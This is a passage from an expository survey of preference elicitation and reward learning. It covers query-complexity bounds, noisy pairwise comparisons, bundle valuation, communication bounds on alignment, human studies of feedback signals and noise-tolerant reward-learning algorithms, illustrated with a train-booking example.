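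They also tested an error-tolerant version on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. It needed answers on 14.5 percent of pairs with the sounds placed in two dimensions and 18.5 percent in three. The resulting rankings contradicted 31 and 29 percent of the judgements, but the positions, which came from all the judgements, already contradicted 23 and 21 percent. Most of the error therefore came from inconsistent judgements or a poor fit between the sounds and the model, and only a small part from asking fewer questions. A designer who relies on a few features should expect such errors, since people's preferences may depend on something the features don't record.

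### The price of close calls

If a person gives the same wrong answer whenever the machine repeats a question, no protocol can guarantee the exact ranking. In Jamieson and Nowak's method, the machine decides between A and B by asking how each compares with C, with D and so on, and counting how many results put A ahead and how many put B ahead. This gives an approximately correct ranking, and the average number of questions is proportional to d log² n.

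The number of questions needed also depends on how close the options are. If β is 20 and the traveller's mistakes are independent, a machine that repeats "A or B?" and takes the majority answer needs about 67 answers to be right 95 percent of the time. For C and D, three answers are enough for it to be right 99 percent of the time. Halving a small utility gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

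*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of questions needed when people's mistakes follow this kind of formula. The bound depends on the features of the options and the person's true weights, so two people who face the same timetable can need very different numbers of questions. It doesn't cover exact ties, which no number of forced choices could settle.

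### Finding one good option

A traveller buying a ticket does not need a complete ranking of journeys. The table shows how much easier the task becomes when she needs only one journey out of 1,000, assuming her answers contain no errors.

| Goal | What the machine knows about the options | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank them all | nothing | at least 8,530 |
| Rank them all | three features | at least 55 |
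| Find the best | nothing | 999 |
| Find the best | three features | at least 10 |
| Find one in the top 10 percent, with 95 percent probability | nothing | 28 |

Without features, finding the best journey takes 999 comparisons because every other journey has to lose at least once, and each comparison has only one loser. The method in the last row draws 29 journeys at random and finds the best of them. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 29 is in the top tenth, and the chance would be the same if there were a million to choose from.

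Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test. An optician may have millions of prescriptions to choose from, but finds a good one by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. Presumably this works because she understands how the prescriptions relate to each other.

These figures suggest that a booking site gains more from finding the right features and accepting a near-best train than from slightly reducing the number of questions needed for a full ranking. If the machine confuses A with B, the traveller loses only 0.02 in utility, so there is little point in asking her 67 times.

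### Approvals with comparisons

Suppose the machine has to predict which trains the traveller would approve. If only price matters, it can sort the n trains by price and find the point where she stops approving them in about log₂ n questions.

With two features, yes-or-no approvals can be much less efficient. Suppose 1,000 trains lie on an arc that runs from slow and cheap to fast and expensive and bulges outwards in the middle. Each train is then the only one a traveller would accept under some linear utility function and approval threshold. When she rejects a train, the machine learns almost nothing about the others, so it may have to ask about nearly all of them.

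Comparisons solve this problem. Under a linear utility function, her utility rises along the arc to a single peak and then falls. The machine can ask her to compare two neighbouring trains in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the peak, and repeat. It finds her favourite after about ten comparisons, then asks whether she approves of that train. If she doesn't, she wouldn't approve of any. If she does, the machine needs at most about 20 more approval questions to find where her approval ends on each side. The total is at most about 31 questions, instead of up to 1,000.

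In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) prove that this works for any set of options with two features. Their algorithm repeatedly samples 30 options, asks whether the person approves each one, and uses at most 30 comparisons to find the approved and rejected options closest to her bar. It then infers as many other approvals as it can.

The inferences assume that her utility function is linear. Suppose she approves a train that scores 0.5 on both cheapness and speed, and prefers one that scores 0.7 on cheapness and 0.4 on speed. She therefore gains from giving up 0.1 of speed for 0.2 of cheapness, and linearity means she would gain just as much from doing it again. So the machine can infer, without asking, that she would also approve a train that scores 0.9 on cheapness and 0.3 on speed.

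With three or more features, the saving requires further conditions. The table shows how the number of questions grows with the number of options, n, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Options | Approvals and comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Two features | log n |
| d features, each option described in B bits | B · log n |
| d features, every option at least γ from the boundary | d · log(ρ/γ) · log n |
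| Three features, neither condition | n in the worst case |

γ is called the margin, and ρ is the length of the longest feature vector. The B · log n row applies to the trains, because describing one takes only a few bits. A score from 0 to 1 with one decimal place has eleven possible values, which take four bits, so three scores take 12 bits. A wide margin doesn't guarantee that few questions are needed unless the number of features is also limited. Kane and colleagues construct n options with n + 1 features and a good margin that still require a number of questions proportional to n.

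All these results follow from a quantity called the inference dimension. It is the smallest number k such that any set of k options includes at least one where the person's answers about the others determine whether she approves it. For options with two features, it is 5. The number of questions grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite, but can grow with 1/ε if it is infinite, where ε is the share of options the machine may get wrong. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses an average-case version of this dimension to show that the number of questions can stay low even when the worst-case dimension is infinite.

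Kane and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, even when two options are almost equally good. They leave mistakes in comparisons to future work and suggest the Bradley–Terry model as one way to represent them.

A machine may also need fewer questions if it can invent the options it asks about. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) studies functions that stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. It proves that a machine can learn such a function from fewer answers by making up its own examples than by choosing them from a fixed pool, whatever method it uses to choose. But invented options can be hard to judge. A traveller, for example, may not know what to say about a free first-class train that takes three days to reach the next town. Kane and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which learning from arbitrary invented examples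 worked poorly, possibly because some of the examples made no sense to people.

### Bundles of goods

So far the person has chosen one option at a time. If she can combine 30 extras, such as a meal, a flexible ticket and a lounge pass, there are more than a billion possible bundles, and she could value each one differently. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) ask whether a protocol could divide a set of goods among several people without collecting a value for every bundle.

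Nisan and Segal prove that any protocol that finds the most valuable division of goods must also find supporting prices, which are prices for bundles at which everyone would choose the share they receive. With L goods and two people, this can require a separate price for each of the 2^L − 1 bundles, so the communication needed in the worst case grows exponentially with L, even if both people answer truthfully.

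With two people, giving everything to whoever values the whole set most achieves at least half the highest possible value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing a larger share than this rule takes exponential communication, even if the division need not be the best one.

The bound applies to dividing goods between people. A single traveller who faces fixed prices can name the extras she wants in 30 yes-or-no answers, but she first has to find her favourite among a billion bundles, which is the difficult part. If the machine can only show her pairs of bundles and has no information about how their values are related, it may need more than a billion comparisons.

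Restrictions on the values make the problem manageable. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the machine needs one value per item, 30 in total. If pairs of items can also interact, it needs 465 values. Suppose the traveller would pay 10 euros for a reserved seat, 8 for a meal and 15 for both. The interaction is then −3, and the machine can use it in every bundle that contains both. For any fixed limit on how many items interact at once, the number of questions is polynomial in L, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of L.

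Nisan and Segal show that communication is also polynomial when the items are substitutes in a strict economic sense, because one price per item is then enough. Communication can still be exponential under a slightly weaker restriction, that each extra item adds less value the more items a person already has. When all L items are identical, the exact solution takes about L numbers, but a close approximation takes a number of bits proportional to log L.

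A machine can find the best division of items without learning everyone's values in full. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, identify this as the main difference between elicitation and ordinary learning, which aims to learn the whole concept. Suppose one traveller values a lounge pass at 30 euros and a meal at 5, while another values them at 10 and 20. Suppose also that neither would pay more for both than for the two separately. The first should then get the pass and the second the meal, for a total value of 50 euros. Giving both to one person is worth at most 35, so the machine can skip asking about the pair. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, also use methods from learning theory for this kind of problem.

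### Few questions, slow computation

A protocol can need few answers and still be unusable because the computer takes too long to process them. For example, when a machine fits a linear rule to answers that are all correct, linear programming quickly finds weights that fit them. If some answers are wrong, there may be no weights that fit them all. The machine could then look for the weights that contradict the fewest answers, but it would have to work out which answers to ignore, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers out of 100.

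With three features, the machine doesn't have to try every possible set of weights. The lines from 100 comparisons cut the weight triangle into at most 5,051 regions, and the machine can count the contradictions in each. With 20 features, there can be more than 10²⁰ regions. In general, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

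The problem is hard because it assumes nothing about which answers are wrong. If mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model and utility is linear, the likelihood has no false peaks, so a machine can approach the best fit by repeatedly improving its weights in small steps. This maximises likelihood rather than minimising the number of contradictions, but it is fast even with many features. Escamocher's method avoids the difficulty differently, by checking only a random sample of weight vectors.

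Kane and colleagues describe a case where the number of questions is small but the running time is an open problem. With N yes-or-no features there are 2^N options, and a linear rule decides which ones a person approves. By asking for approvals and comparisons, a machine can learn her verdict on every option with a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than N². But the obvious implementation checks every undecided option after each round, which is about a trillion checks with 40 features. For options with two features, *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) shows that the machine can learn with few questions, little computing time and a fixed number of remembered examples.

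A machine can also waste questions on cases where a person is almost equally likely to say yes or no. If it keeps asking until it determines which way she leans, it may never finish. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this problem, and describes it as the first computationally efficient one to exponentially reduce the number of labels needed without assuming that such close cases are rare.

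### Nayebi's bounds for alignment

Some theorists have used communication bounds to study how hard AI alignment is in general. Nayebi (2026; first circulated in 2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, across M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states of the world and an objective that scores each state between 0 and 1.

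The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and each has some private information. They take turns announcing the score they expect, and revise their beliefs after each message. They agree when, with probability at least 1 − δ, no two agents' expectations differ by more than ε on any task.

Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to

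M · N² · log(1/ε)

The agents can always reach agreement with a number of messages at most proportional to

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

The first term in the upper bound is the time the agents need to find a common prior, a set of starting beliefs that they could all have shared. As long as they disagree, at least one of them learns something new within a number of messages proportional to N. Their information can become more precise only a limited number of times, because there are only D states. In the second stage, their expectations move like a random walk until they are close enough. The analysis of this stage relies on an earlier result by Scott Aaronson.

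For one person, one machine and one task, the upper bound is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The lower bound grows only with log(1/ε), which leaves a large gap. Nayebi narrows the gap for protocols in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a fixed factor and the agents establish a common prior in a particular way, showing that they need a number of bits at least proportional to M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are.

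Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. The general lower bound supports this only if the number of objectives, M, is enormous, because the bound grows in direct proportion to M.

Agents with limited computing power may need much longer. For two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances, the upper bound on basic operations is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Nayebi guarantees this bound for one protocol, and a better protocol might be far faster. A separate lower bound shows that protocols based on random sampling can take time exponential in D, but its proof uses agents whose beliefs differ only about an extremely rare event. This supports Nayebi's recommendation to test dangerous situations deliberately instead of waiting for random samples to include them.

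The model fits a traveller and a booking machine only loosely. Its agents are uncertain about the state of the world, whereas the machine is mainly uncertain about what the traveller wants, so a designer would have to include her preferences in the state. Four journeys would then require at least 24 states, one for each ranking. But the traveller already knows which state is true, and the machine can find out with five well-chosen comparisons. When one side knows the answer, the number of questions can grow with log D instead of D.

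The model also assumes that each agent knows what the others could learn in every state, and that they all revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. The version for limited agents drops the first assumption but requires them to sample from each other's beliefs, which a traveller can't do with a language model. The requirement on messages is easier to meet, because the upper bound still holds if the agents only say whether their expectation is high, medium or low.

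Agreement is also a different goal from learning someone's preferences. If the traveller wants C but the machine persuades her to expect more from D, the two can agree perfectly and the machine will still book the wrong train.

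## What people find easy to give and how reliable it is

People find some signals much harder to give than others, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. Both facts can matter more than the number of questions, but most bounds on that number treat every question as equally easy and every mistake as random.

### Studies that compare signals directly

The broadest direct comparison is the 2021 user study in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. Each of its 144 participants answered five questions for each of four kinds of signal. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on photo captions.

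| Kind of signal | Spacecraft | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | fly the craft with four keys | type a caption |
| Categorising | thumbs up or down for one landing | thumbs up or down for one caption |
| Sorting | pick the better of two landings | pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | mark the best part of a landing | mark the parts of the picture that best justify a caption |

The researchers measured mental effort by asking participants to rate it and by having them press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main question was taking up most of their attention. In both tasks, evaluating demanded the most effort and was the least usable. Showing and categorising were the easiest, and pairwise comparisons came in between.

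Participants found demonstrating about as easy as giving a thumbs-up, even though someone who presses one of four keys 20 times has about a trillion sequences to choose from. The researchers had expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers. Presumably participants just flew the craft without thinking about the alternatives. They also found demonstrations easier to give than comparisons, although Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down preferences further than unlimited demonstrations.

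The result for evaluating is weak evidence about corrections like "no, B", because the study tested only marking. The researchers put the two in the same group because both let a person choose which part of a behaviour to comment on. They also argue, plausibly, that tiring questions may produce worse data, but their nine measures cover effort, speed, confidence and usability, not whether the answers were right.

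*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of signal in ten simulated environments, with a program giving the signals instead of a person. Descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions, generally gave the best results. To produce them, the program sorted the robot's behaviour into as many as 10,000 groups and calculated each group's average reward. No person could do that, so the result shows how much descriptions could teach a machine but not whether people can give them. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to measure how noisy each kind of signal is.

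Eight people rated robot behaviour for Kharyal and colleagues. They often gave different ratings to behaviours that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater would not do. Even so, robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. The differences in ratings may not all be mistakes, since a person can dislike a clumsy movement that the official reward function ignores.

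### How the signals do on the four tests

A signal is natural if people can give it quickly and consistently, without training and without knowing their whole utility function. The table collects the evidence on speed, effort and consistency from the studies described so far. A dash marks missing evidence.

| Signal | Seconds per answer | Reported effort | Evidence on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
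| Approval or rating | 4.4 for one word | low | different ratings for behaviours with similar rewards |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.8 for two pictures | 2.75 out of 5 | – |
| Best of several | 6.5 for four words | – | 83 of 101 people passed every check question |
| Full ranking | 17.3 for four words | 2.25 out of 5 | 63 of 101 people passed every check question |
| Demonstration | – | low | – |
| Marking part of a proposal | – | high | – |
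| Correcting a robot by hand | – | – | people tended to withhold corrections from the robot that needed them most |
| Reason for a judgement | – | no clear increase | – |
| Moving a bound | 9.7 | 3.75 out of 5 | – |
| Stated importance weights | – | – | predicted a different choice in 16 to 21 percent of decisions |
| Comment on a robot's movement | 11 percent less than a comparison | mixed | – |

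These figures come from different tasks, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Approving options and picking the best of a few have the strongest record.

The table has no column for training because researchers nearly always gave participants instructions or practice first. We therefore know how well people do after brief training, but not how well they do without it, as when a traveller uses a booking site for the first time. All the signals in the table except stated importance weights pass the fourth test by design.

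The largest gap in the evidence is about consistency. Testing it properly would mean asking the same person equivalent questions in different forms and checking whether the answers agree. The comparison of stated weights with choices comes close, but most of the other studies used each kind of signal separately.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Two psychologists, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, ran this kind of check with gambles in 1971. One of their pairs was:

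- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 73 percent of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, whereas random mistakes would have produced both kinds. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

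They proposed that people use a different procedure for each question. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, but when they choose between two bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. There is no more reason to treat one answer as a person's real preference than the other.

Suppose the traveller picks journey A over journey B, but gives B a 7 and A a 6 when rating them one at a time. Her choice rules out every weight vector that puts B ahead, and her ratings rule out every one that puts A ahead, so no weight vector is consistent with both. A machine that allows for random errors would estimate that she finds A and B about equal, even though she had a clear preference both times.

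This is a problem for methods that combine ratings with comparisons, because these methods assume that one utility function produces both. It is safer to ask in the form closest to the eventual decision. For example, if the machine will pick one train from several, choices among trains are better evidence than prices or ratings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets of nearly equal average value, so their experiments don't show that people invent all their preferences on the spot. The traveller is much less likely to reverse her clear preference for C over D than her slight one for A over B.

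### When people judge something else

Even a person with stable preferences may answer a different question from the one the response model assumes. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that modeling people as rational apart from unbiased noise is too simple, and that researchers need more realistic models to design and test their algorithms.

One such mismatch arises when people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose the traveller is four stops from the city and each stop she rides has a reward of −1. In one clip she rides two stops towards the city, and in another she rides two stops the wrong way. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time.

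Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the total reward from a place onwards if she makes the best decisions from there. Here V is −4 at the start, −2 after the good clip and −6 after the bad one. The good clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the bad one has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference and predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the good clip.

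The choice of model also affects what a machine can learn. If each stop had a reward of +1 instead of −1, the best plan would be to ride forever and never arrive. But this change adds the same amount to the total reward of any two clips of equal length, so under the summed-reward model, comparing such clips can't distinguish a traveller who wants to arrive from one who wants to keep riding. The regret model makes it possible to distinguish them from the same comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function whose best plan is correct, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't.

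They tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid of streets. The researchers had taught the participants the rewards as sums of money, and had designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find. The regret model predicted answers better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for pure guessing. But neither model predicted individual answers well. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent, and the summed-reward model about 54 percent.

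The regret model's advantage mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, it led to near-perfect driving more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the trip and involve no chance. Comparisons of whole journeys, like those in the four-train example, therefore avoid the problem. When chance is involved, a poor decision can have a good outcome, as when a traveller books a risky connection and happens to catch it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the question can influence which they judge.

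Another mismatch concerns summaries. Suppose the machine warns the traveller about connections she is likely to miss, and must learn how many false alarms she will tolerate. It could ask her to choose between two warning systems described by their error rates, or it could describe past trips one at a time and ask whether she would have wanted a warning.

Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, use the second approach. They assume a person has a threshold, such as wanting a warning whenever the risk of missing a connection is at least 20 percent. That threshold implies she considers a missed connection four times as bad as a false alarm. The machine finds the threshold by asking about a case near 50 percent risk and halving the remaining range after each answer. If she answers without error, five questions narrow the range to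 1/32 of its original width.

In a test on medical data with simulated experts, this gave an average threshold error of 0.05 to 0.06 after 15 answers. Learning from cases the machine hadn't chosen gave an error of 0.17 to 0.19. The claim that people judge examples more easily than tables of error rates is plausible, but Robertson and colleagues take it from earlier psychological research and ran no experiments with people.

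### Limited attention

People may also overlook the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with a small change to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(η + β·gap)

The gap is the difference in utility the person would find if she considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β can now vary between questions, and is low when the difference is hard to notice. The default η covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of picking the first option.

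Suppose there is no default, but the site hides the fares behind a link and β falls from 20 to 2. The traveller now picks C over D 57 percent of the time instead of 94 percent. A machine that still assumes β = 20 would infer a gap of 0.014 instead of 0.14 and treat two very different journeys as nearly equal.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In both cases, answers split close to 50–50. Hidden differences are especially dangerous when people judge language model output, because a fluent answer can contain a serious mistake that takes work to find.

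The information in each answer falls with the square of attention. If β halves, a given change in the gap shifts her choice probability by only half as much, while her answers vary at random about as much as before. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers. In symbols, the information that one answer gives about the gap is

β² · q(1 − q)

where q is the probability that she picks A. The factor q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so a low β can't be offset by a well-balanced question.

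To find out which of two options is better, with an error rate of at most e, any method needs at least

4(1 − 2e)² / (β · gap)²

answers. For C and D with a 5 percent error rate, that is at least 42 answers when β is 2 and more than 4,100 when β is 0.2. A simple majority vote would need about 140 answers in the first case. When β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

Even an unlimited number of answers would reveal only the sum η + β·gap, not η, β and the gap separately. More answers would make the traveller's 57 percent more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the gap is large and hidden or small and visible. Choosing questions carefully doesn't help either, unless it changes how closely she looks. A machine that assumes β is always high may keep asking about hidden differences, because the even split in her answers makes those questions look informative.

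Uneven attention can also put the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three options X, Y and Z have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. People pick X over Y 60 percent of the time, X over Z 60 percent and Y over Z 88 percent. The better option wins every pair, but X's large advantage over Z is hard to see. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, which puts Y first. Y's clear win over Z raises its score enough to outweigh X's narrow win over Y. Ranking the options by how many pairs each one won would have given the right order.

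Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of X over Y plus the log-odds of Y over Z should equal the log-odds of X over Z, where log-odds are log(q / (1 − q)). Here the first two add up to 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the log-odds of X over Z are 0.4, so no utility function can produce these percentages under that model.

Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Mismatches made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that no single score per model explains the votes exactly, but weak evidence for inattention, because the votes combine many people and prompts, and people who disagree could produce the same pattern. The effect was small and became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a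 win for each side.

A second dataset shows how much people can differ in sensitivity. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. When a difference is small, one answer from the most sensitive participant therefore carries about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive.

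Response times added information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing recommends recording such times to help distinguish options that are close from options whose differences are hidden. The experiment doesn't test that use, because both bars were in plain view. Someone who never opens the link to the fares may answer quickly because she doesn't know she has missed anything.

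### Better questions and tolerant algorithms

Making the difference between options easier to see helps most with inattention. If showing the fares next to each journey raises β from 2 to 20, the minimum number of answers falls by a factor of up to 100. The designer can also tell people whether to judge the decision or its outcome. But the choice of what to highlight can influence the answer. A machine that always printed the fare in red would probably make price look more important than it is.

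Repeating a question helps with random mistakes. Robertson and colleagues ask about several similar cases and stop when one answer leads the other by enough. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion within 5 percent, they need at least ten answers, even if all agree. People may accept that many questions from a medical system, but hardly when buying a train ticket.

Asking a question in both orders makes it possible to remove one kind of default, the habit of favouring whichever option comes first. Suppose this habit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the first journey the traveller sees. With β = 20, she picks A over B 71 percent of the time when A comes first and 48 percent when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds cancels the habit and gives the correct 60 percent. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards a familiar train operator, because that bias moves with the journey. If she never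 looks at the fare, neither repeating the question nor reversing the order corrects for that.

Some algorithms accept that a share of the answers will be wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, present one that works with neural networks as well as with linear utility functions:

1. The machine draws a sample of reward functions from the consistent set.
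2. It collects a batch of ten comparisons on which these reward functions disagree.
3. Each possible reward function gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with.
4. The machine keeps the reward functions with enough votes, and starts the next batch.

If the designer allows for 20 percent wrong answers, a candidate reward function is kept when it agrees with at least eight of the ten answers in a batch. The true reward function is then always kept, as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers. Without this allowance, one wrong answer would remove it permanently.

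Xie and colleagues used simulated control tasks to test the method against one based on PEBBLE, an established way of learning from comparisons. The table shows each method's score as a percentage of the score achieved with the true reward function.

| Task and method | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, PEBBLE | 96 | 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Balancing a pole, batch cutting | 93 | 92 | 88 | 75 |
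| Two-legged walking, PEBBLE | 94 | 89 | 85 | 59 |
| Two-legged walking, batch cutting | 97 | 93 | 95 | 88 |
| Humanoid standing up, PEBBLE | 51 | 41 | 40 | 33 |
| Humanoid standing up, batch cutting | 64 | 70 | 56 | 51 |

These are large improvements, but a program gave all the answers, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. They also set the allowance to the actual error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. In a separate test with 20 percent wrong answers, allowing for 30 percent made little difference, while allowing for none lowered performance considerably.

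The guarantee is more fragile than it appears in the table. If each answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, about a third of batches will contain more than two wrong answers and so rule out the true reward function. The chance that it remains after ten batches is only about 2 percent. Allowing five wrong answers per batch would raise this to about 94 percent, but each batch would rule out far fewer reward functions. Even if the true reward function is ruled out, the machine may still do well with a remaining one that is close to it.

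Random errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate. If most of the questions in a batch depend on fares that the traveller can't see, far more than two of her answers may be wrong. And if she judges clips by regret while the machine adds up rewards, it will treat many of her correct answers as errors. A designer should fix the question and the response model first, then use a tolerant algorithm for the errors that remain.

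### Whether preferences are the right target

All these repairs aim to record people's preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is the wrong goal for many AI systems, because people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and a utility function leaves out the meaning of those values. The paper also argues that preferences change over time and with context, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

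The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A booking assistant, for example, should be honest about fares and shouldn't buy a ticket without permission. It should also refuse to claim a child's discount for an adult traveller, however clearly she says she wants it to.

A designer who accepted this argument would have the machine ask about specific standards, such as "Was this answer honest?" or "Is this what a good assistant would do?", as well as "Which do you prefer?" The machine would also record the reasons behind each judgement and accept "cannot say" as an answer instead of forcing a trade-off between values. It would have to ask people other than the user too, including those the system affects.

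Most of the methods for asking and learning would still be useful, because people can compare, correct and explain judgements about standards too. The same weaknesses would probably remain. A person who overlooks a false claim in an answer will misjudge both whether the answer was honest and whether she likes it.

The objection has less force for narrow tasks. *Beyond Preferences* accepts that learning a reward function can suit limited settings in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing between a cheap train and a comfortable one is usually such a setting. Standards of good assistance would forbid the machine to mislead the traveller about the four journeys, but it would still need to know her preferences to decide whether to book A or C.
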